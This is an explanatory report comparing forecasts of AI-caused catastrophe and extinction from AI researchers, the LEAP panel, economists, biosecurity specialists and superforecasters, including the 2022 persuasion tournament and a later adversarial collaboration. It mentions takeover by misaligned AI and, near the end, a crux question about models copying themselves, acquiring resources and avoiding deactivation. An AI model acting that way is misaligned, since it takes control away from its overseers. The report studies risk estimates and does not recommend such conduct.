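We also cannot infer a person's risk estimate from their policy preferences. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might want a slowdown because 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million. Someone who puts it at 20% might oppose a slowdown for fear that careful developers would stop while careless ones continued. People also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as concern about jobs.

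*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. It asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing that development. The signatories did not have to say how large they thought the risk was, or that they wanted to slow down now. Because they chose to sign, their number doesn't measure what share of their colleagues agree.

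The table lists only surveys that asked for a probability, so it leaves out these policy questions. "Extremely bad" refers to the five-outcome question, and "extinction" includes similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment.

| Group | Year | Question | Median | Mean | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | – | 21% |
| AI authors | 2019 | Extremely bad outcome | 2% | – | 20% |
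| AI authors | 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| AI authors | 2022 | Extinction from AI advances, no date | 5% | 15.7% | 17% |
| AI authors | 2022 | Extinction from inability to control AI, no date | 10% | 20.5% | 17% |
| AI authors | 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| AI authors | 2023 | Extinction from AI advances, no date | 5% | 16.2% | 15% |
| AI authors | 2023 | Extinction from inability to control AI, no date | 10% | 19.4% | 15% |
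| AI authors | 2023 | Extinction from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 15% |
| AI safety researchers | 2021 | Future drastically worse because of too little safety research | 20% | about 30% | 38% |
| AI safety researchers | 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI did not do what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% | 38% |

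## Estimates by superforecasters, economists and other domain scientists

Most of the researchers in those surveys answered once, and nobody will ever score their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years. LEAP puts new questions to the same people about once a month, and the outcomes of some questions will be known within a year or two. It is the best current source of risk estimates from people outside AI research.

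### The panel

At its launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues wanted people a government would likely consult. They invited the most-cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks, along with everyone on Time magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI. Invitees could also recommend others.

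LEAP therefore favours prominent experts, unlike the surveys by Grace and colleagues. It also has few members from the leading AI companies. Of its 76 industry members, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Industry staff were the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 on the researchers' list of industry staff, 57 took part (3.5%), compared with 96 of 881 policy professionals (11%).

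Panelists receive historical data with each question and explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

### Whether the four fields differ

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four kinds of expert in those first three surveys, which covered AI progress, science and adoption. This is surprising, because economists have a reputation for doubting AI, and company employees have one for overrating it. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

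The researchers compared every pair of fields on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold they used, and they considered 32 close enough to that. The comparisons are not independent, because the same 68 economists answered every question, so a few unusually bold or cautious ones could produce many significant results. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce a count that high only about 1% of the time. Small differences between the fields are possible, but the count is weak evidence for them.

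A sample of this size would probably detect a large difference between computer scientists and economists, but not a small one. One question asked what share of sales of new American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI helped to discover. A quarter of the experts said less than 10%, and another quarter said at least half. Answers that far apart have a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points. With that much spread, a comparison of 76 people with 68 would detect a true average difference of 15 points more than 80% of the time, but a difference of five points less than 20% of the time.

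A gap of a few percentage points matters much more in catastrophe forecasts, where it can be the difference between 1% and 3%. The institute's summary of its 2026 risk survey doesn't break down the results by field, and agreement between fields about drug sales is weak evidence that they agree about the risk of mass death.

The early surveys show that a person's field is a poor guide to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in the experts' answers came from differences between individuals and 49% from each individual's own uncertainty. The experts' professions explained very little of the disagreement between individuals.

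### The risk survey of 2026

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered AI catastrophes and equally deadly ones from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' overall medians and, in its account of the main findings, their answers for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

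| Experts' median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, overall | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, rapid progress | – | – | 15% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into acting.

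The overall medians imply a fairly steady risk. They rise by about 0.09 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 (1.7 points in total) and by 0.06 points a year over the following fifty years. The medians for different dates may come from different people, so this only roughly describes what any individual believes. A steady risk fits poorly with the view that the danger is concentrated in a few years around the arrival of superhuman AI, but experts who held that view and were unsure of the date could produce equally smooth forecasts.

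The experts also think AI accounts for a large part of all catastrophic risk. The institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk by 2100. The median was 67% if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Experts with high ratios argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. The experts disagree partly about how to classify risks. If someone uses a chatbot to help design a virus, one expert may call the resulting pandemic AI-caused and another may call it biological, even though they agree on how likely it is.

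The public thought the survey's lesser harm, an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, was much less likely than experts and superforecasters did. The public's median estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it occurs, will occur by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

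That 70% suggests that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction don't reflect complacency about AI. The institute's summary gives the 2026 catastrophe medians for experts only. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.1%. Any AI catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so the experts' estimates of 2% for catastrophe and 62% for harm suggest that about one in thirty harmful futures includes a catastrophe by 2050.

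The rest of the survey concerned politics and crime. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models.

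The experts also forecast how many of today's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040, as China and Russia are now. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them. Those who expected more said that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. The experts expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

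The panel's 2% estimate for 2050 is lower than some other forecasts. The median forecast from the four AI models behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) was 6% for a similar question in September.

### What economists expect

Economists study what happens after a powerful technology arrives, but they have no special insight into whether an AI system would escape human control. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, which may help explain why only 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those on the invitation list. Reweighting their answers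 to correct for this lowered the growth forecasts slightly.

Respondents gave the probabilities that a panel of experts would judge AI progress up to 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Economists on average gave slow progress 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Superforecasters gave 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public 41%, 41% and 18%. AI experts also thought rapid progress the least likely, but they disagreed widely about slow progress. A quarter gave it less than 17%, and another quarter more than 60%.

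The groups also nearly agreed on economic growth, except when they were asked to assume rapid progress. The table shows median forecasts of average annual growth in US output over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
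| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The widest gap in the table is between the economists' 3.5% and the AI experts' 5.3%. Over twenty years, an economy would double at 3.5% annual growth and nearly triple at 5.3%. Economists explained their more cautious forecast by citing the slow adoption of earlier technologies, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. Even so, they expected rapid progress to have large effects on work. Their median forecast was that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% now to 55% in 2050.

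Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for each scenario as well as overall, so they could separate disagreement about what kind of AI to expect from disagreement about what the same AI would lead to.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.3% otherwise. One gives rapid progress a probability of 7% and the other 20%, which are the lower and upper quartiles of the economists' answers. Weighted by these probabilities, their growth forecasts are 2.38% and 2.54%, so a sizeable disagreement about the probability barely changes the forecast. Now suppose both give rapid progress a probability of 14%, but one expects it to bring 3.5% growth and the other 10%. Their forecasts become 2.47% and 3.38%. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10% in the rapid scenario.

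Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run was about how a given level of AI progress would affect the economy. The researchers present this as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. They also found that differences between groups were small compared with those within each group.

LEAP provides some separate evidence that experts and superforecasters expect similar AI progress. Its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked both groups when artificial general intelligence will arrive, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Both gave an 80% chance that it will come before 2100. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

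A weakness of the economists' study is that its scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030, while its long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree that AI will surpass humans by 2030 may still disagree about the next twenty years, with one expecting progress to level off and the other expecting AI to design ever better AI. The method would count this as a disagreement about economic effects, although it is about capabilities. The finding is therefore more secure for the near term than for 2050. The safer claim is that agreeing on AI in 2030 would leave most of the long-run disagreement in place.

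The growth forecasts are also weak evidence about catastrophe. A median forecast is only the middle of the range a person considers possible, so someone could forecast 3.5% growth and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe. The economists' pessimistic forecasts are slightly more informative. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw only a 10% chance that annual growth in the late 2040s would be below 1%. A catastrophe in those years would probably push growth far below that, so this economist presumably puts its chance at less than 10%. But that is a loose limit, and it doesn't cover a catastrophe in the 2030s, because the economy might be recovering and growing quickly by the late 2040s.

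### What biosecurity experts expect

Biologists can judge one of the most frequently discussed AI risks, that AI helps someone cause an epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology specialists and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the yearly chance that people accidentally or deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000.

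The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the researchers asked the specialists to assume that a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% when the specialists also assumed two safeguards: AI companies protect their models against misuse and don't release the weights, and firms that make synthetic DNA must screen orders and customers.

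If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year for 25 years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 31%, compared with 7% at the baseline rate and 10% with the safeguards. Most of the specialists had expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. When the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that an OpenAI model had reached it in April 2025, so the specialists' higher risk estimate already applied.

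These figures are much more useful for policy than a single p(doom), because they show how much a particular capability adds to the risk and how much a particular safeguard removes. They are also easier to relate to evidence, since there are records of past laboratory accidents and attempted attacks. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is about 8,000 times smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity, and a specialist who accepts the 1.5% may think a pathogen on the larger scale is barely possible or the natural next step. The estimates also leave out every danger from AI that doesn't involve disease.

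### Forecasters who see much more risk

Forecasters with good track records do not all give low estimates. In 2022, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong results in public competitions, estimated about a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In the tournament that year, the median superforecaster gave about a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction. Measured as odds, Samotsvety's estimate is about 15 times the first figure and 87 times the second.

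Neither factor measures how much the two sets of forecasters disagree, because they estimated different things. Samotsvety's estimate includes takeovers without mass death, which the tournament's questions left out, while the tournament's catastrophe figure includes mass deaths from people misusing AI. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before sufficiently advanced AI existed, which raises its estimate somewhat.

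Samotsvety's members had probably thought about AI for longer, and knew more about it, than the typical superforecaster in the tournament. That could make their estimate better informed, but it could also mean that a few people who already found the subject important had talked one another into a shared view. This risk is smaller among 80 or so superforecasters with varied interests. The groups' track records don't show which explanation is right, because both come mainly from short-run questions.

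The gap is so large that the two groups would very likely still disagree somewhat if they answered the same question. An outsider who decides to rely on forecasters for AI risk estimates therefore has to choose which forecasters to rely on.

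## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If people disagree about a risk because each knows something the other doesn't, discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The participants argued online from June to October and wrote more than five million words, but at the end the median AI specialist still thought AI-caused extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did.

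### Rules and rewards

In the summer of 2021, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the first superforecasters, applied for a grant to run the tournament. A few months before it started, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run danger.

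The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used publications and work histories to decide who counted as an expert, and a third person settled their disagreements. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the participants were a convenience sample of people willing to spend months on the project, and that he doesn't claim they represent experts in general.

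Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters had to deal with each other's arguments directly. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout.

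Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer the rest too. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, and the definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe alone was about three pages long.

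The institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the short-run questions. Such bonuses could not work for 2100, since few people care about a small prize they would collect in 78 years. For the long-run questions, the institute paid participants for predicting what other groups would say. It also asked participants for their own beliefs without paying for those answers, which are the source of most of the published medians.

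The payment for persuasion depended on teammates' votes on whose comments and explanations had been most useful. This rewarded helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as changing minds. People may find an explanation useful because it supports what they already think.

### The forecasts for 2100

The medians below come from the end of the tournament. A catastrophe is again the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

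| Event by 2100 | Which experts | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | All fields | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | All fields | 6% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI specialists | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | Nuclear specialists | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts in the AI rows specialise in AI and are a different group from those in the first two rows. Specialists in existential risk as a whole gave a higher estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction, 4.75%, than the AI specialists did. Experts in other fields also had to answer the AI questions, but their answers are harder to interpret. One biologist admitted to having followed everyone else's predictions on AI, with little to add. A median for all 80 experts would therefore mix independent judgments about AI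 with copied ones.

The AI specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen than about whether it would cause extinction. Dividing the extinction medians by the catastrophe medians suggests, very roughly, that the specialists thought one AI catastrophe in four would kill everyone, and the superforecasters one in six. The superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, nearly twice their figure for AI, but expected only about one in 54 to end in extinction.

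The participants also forecast AI's progress and its effects on the economy. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups disagreed much more about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. The AI specialists gave this a 25% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

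The later dates account for some of the superforecasters' lower risk estimates, but probably not most of the gap. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when the institute asked them to assume that AI with human-level abilities or a transformative effect on the economy would arrive by 2070. That is still a third of what the AI specialists gave without that assumption.

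### AI compared with nuclear war and pandemics

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, measured in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. For extinction, this contrast nearly disappears in relative terms. The gap is 2.6 points for AI and about half a point for nuclear war, but the specialists' estimate is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war. The nuclear comparison rests on only about ten specialists.

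On pandemics, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and a 0.01% chance of extinction from one. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to wipe out humanity. By contrast, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* had estimated the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about thirty times that from nuclear war. The biologist who followed others on AI expected more biological catastrophes than the superforecasters did, because of advances in synthetic biology. He couldn't convince them, partly because a rule against sharing information that could help someone cause harm kept some relevant evidence out of the discussion.

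For natural threats such as asteroids and solar flares, experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.004%, and superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure. Karger had thought beforehand that experts might be more alarmed about everything, and he takes this result as evidence against that. It does show that experts can give very small probabilities. But both groups could use the same record of past impacts, so their agreement is weaker evidence about how experts behave when there is no such record. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for disease and nuclear weapons.

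### How far the discussion moved them

Before participants saw each other's forecasts, the median AI specialist gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk by about half in percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

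All of this narrowing came from the specialists. The superforecasters moved slightly further from the specialists' original position after months of contact with them. Karger offers two explanations for the specialists' change: persuasion and the growing attention to AI safety in the news at the time. He doesn't put much weight on the change, because it is statistically significant by the usual test only if every forecast is independent, and the participants had been reading one another's arguments in teams.

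Estimates for 2050 and for extinction from any cause also converged somewhat. Otherwise, the institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. One person who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 22% later wrote that seeing everyone's results had hardly changed that estimate.

This puzzled the organisers because an AI specialist's estimate is itself evidence, since it may reflect something a superforecaster has missed. If a superforecaster at 0.5% gave a specialist's estimate of 6% just a tenth of the weight in a weighted arithmetic average, the superforecaster's estimate would rise to 1.05%. The superforecasters' median instead fell to 0.38%.

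A careful reasoner could still remain unpersuaded. Someone who finds the other side's best arguments weaker than expected has a reason to move further from that side's view. But the two groups would have to judge each other's arguments very differently for neither to move much, and each had months to find out why the other wasn't convinced.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, rather than methodically applying Bayes' rule. They may have done so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, the researchers report that participants who were strongly worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how much long-run AI risk other participants saw.

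This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Someone who sincerely expects AI to improve gradually and then become dangerous would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. Both findings concern the most worried participants, so they do little to explain why the superforecasters didn't change their estimates.

### What participants complained about

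Many participants blamed the way the organisers ran the discussion. Damien Laird, a participant, couldn't recall ever changing his mind in a comment thread where people reply hours or days later, and kept wanting to set up calls. Another participant wrote under the institute's announcement that one pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes, but feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning behind the forecast. The dozen or so teammates were mostly anonymous, and their notes often looked hastily written.

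Participants' effort varied enormously. One participant estimated that only a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A third found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, so people who left early may have seen the tournament at its worst.

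One participant claimed that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one. This is hard to reconcile with Karger's account, in which the superforecasters had earned the title in Tetlock's earlier research. If the organisers misclassified others too, the low medians would partly reflect the views of people with no special forecasting record.

Participants on both sides complained that the other side knew too little about AI. A superforecaster who took the risk seriously found that many others dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and couldn't get them to look more closely. The superforecaster's main success was with a person who thought it a mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect, but became less sure of this after being pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A more sceptical participant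 thought that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views. If either complaint was true, the side making it had a reason not to update towards the other.

Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, accepts much of this. He says some conversations were excellent and others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." In some, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would ask why a philosopher's opinion counted as evidence, and the two would make no progress. In others, someone would point out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate would change their forecast. But he says critics can make the same complaint about any survey of busy people, and he knows of no earlier study of these risks that got as much engagement from experts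 and superforecasters.

Dropout is a more serious problem for measuring persuasion. According to a reader of the report, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. If those rates apply to the original 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters remained. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, so with this many gone, a superforecaster in a mixed team may have had few chances to question an AI specialist.

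Karger agrees that dropout was a big problem for measuring how beliefs changed, though not for the overall medians. He thinks most of the people who left would not have changed their minds anyway. That is a guess, since they weren't there to show it, and the experts who found the other side's arguments most tiresome may have left first.

The participants also had too much to discuss. The superforecaster counted 59 questions, and the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many of them. The superforecaster would have preferred to focus on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability, and thought that further discussion added much less after a couple of weeks. Karger now says that he would ask fewer questions, guide the debate more and recruit experts from a clearly defined population.

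The working paper received two evaluations, including The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, later used the AI model Claude to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the final journal version. Some revisions seemed to reflect the reviews, but according to the comparison, that version omitted several major suggestions, including further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or Claude might be wrong. Better statistics would be especially useful for understanding why the specialists' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, since nobody knows how much teammates influenced one another.

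### Whether better debate would have worked

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested the idea that people needed more time on AI. In its follow-up collaboration, the 22 concerned and sceptical participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, with much more help in finding the sources of their disagreement. Their views again changed little, which counts against the idea that shallow engagement was the main obstacle to agreement in 2022. But the institute had chosen these participants for their strong disagreement, and people with less settled views might respond more to argument.

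The tournament is good evidence that putting experts and superforecasters on the same online team, and paying them to persuade each other, doesn't reliably produce agreement about distant risks. It is much weaker evidence about persuasion in general, because everyone went through the same four stages. No comparison group received four months of news without debating, and none met face to face. With such groups, the organisers could have told whether the AI specialists became less worried because of the debate or would have done so anyway.

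The tournament also could not show which side should have changed its estimates. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes, all of them short-run. Participants last revised their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and before most of the public had used a capable chatbot.

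The two groups disagreed much less about what to do about the risks. In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. They differed only on how to spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. In the closing survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second on that question.

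## Why the groups disagree

In April and May 2023, after the tournament had failed to produce agreement, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 concerned and sceptical participants. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

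### More time and better discussion

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended most of them, and the researchers expected each to give a probability above 10%. Because the participants were selected for their differing views, the gap between the groups doesn't measure the gap between a typical expert and a typical superforecaster.

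The sceptics read a long series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Sceptics and concerned participants also met one to one in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the same reason, unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected.

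Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics' list leaves out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

It is also fairly normal for such projects to end without agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too mixed to classify.

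### How the researchers scored a crux

If two people disagree about AI risk by 2100 because they expect different things by 2030, the events of the next few years should bring their estimates closer. The participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, the near-term questions that might explain such a disagreement. They turned 33 into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that got about an hour.

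For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. Those answers and a participant's overall estimate of catastrophe determine the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen. Suppose Alice puts the overall probability of catastrophe at 20%, the probability of the event at 35%, and the probability of catastrophe if the event happens at 28%. Her estimate without the event must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%, because her estimates for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to 20%.

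The value of information measures how much Alice expects to learn from the answer. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux event, it is

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is zero if her estimate stays where it is and grows as the estimate moves. The logarithms give more weight to changes among very small probabilities than a simple difference in percentage points would. Rosenberg and colleagues then divide the result by what Alice would learn from a crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe happens. Her question scores 2.08% of that maximum, which was close to the median scores of the concerned group's best questions.

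A second measure, the value of discrimination, applies to a pair of people. It compares how far apart their estimates are now with how far apart they will be, on average, once both people know the answer to a question. For some questions, learning the answer moves the estimates further apart.

### The questions that mattered

For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own risk estimates had halved. If the researchers said so, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Of the questions that resolve by 2030,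 this one was the most likely to widen the gap between the groups.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably reasoned that if people whose judgment they trust had changed their minds, strong new evidence must have turned up. They doubt that participants meant to copy their friends. But the answers also show that each group expected to learn little from the other's experts.

Some popular topics of public debate were nearly useless as cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median person on either side, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year up to 2030 and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment.

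The question that did most to narrow the disagreement concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. In one of its two versions, the question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. This fits what the sceptics said throughout, that theoretical arguments did not persuade them but a demonstration might.

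The wording may make the question hard to settle. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found parts of it confusing, and thought that one criterion would be much harder than the others for models that run on specialised hardware. Humans would need a team of engineers to meet it.

### Why the best crux closes only about one point

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the METR question with a pair of participants, one sceptical and one concerned, for whom it had a middling effect. The sceptic thought a positive finding was 15% likely, and the concerned participant thought it was 31.5% likely.

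| | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned participant's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To average the two possible gaps, the researchers needed one probability for the finding. They took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The published figure is 21.48 points. It seems to come from calculating a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and then applying that percentage to the 22.7 points.)

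The effect is small mostly because of arithmetic. A consistent person can't expect evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they should move it now. The concerned participant's two possible estimates, weighted by 31.5% and 68.5%, average exactly their current 22.9%. If both people gave the finding the same probability, and the concerned participant stayed above the sceptic in both cases, their expected gap in percentage points would be the same as today's, however dramatic the finding was. The whole one-point reduction therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely METR is to find these abilities.

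To close most of the gap, a crux would have to be an event that one side nearly expects, the other nearly rules out, and both would treat as close to decisive. None of the 33 questions described such an event. Perhaps nobody thought of the right question, but the two sides may also have expected rather similar things by 2030.

The result is an average over a likely quiet outcome and a less likely alarming one, so it doesn't show that events before 2030 can only move people by a point. After a positive finding, the median sceptic would be at 1% and the median concerned participant still at 25%, which would reduce the ratio of their odds from about 333 to about 33. The researchers also didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together.

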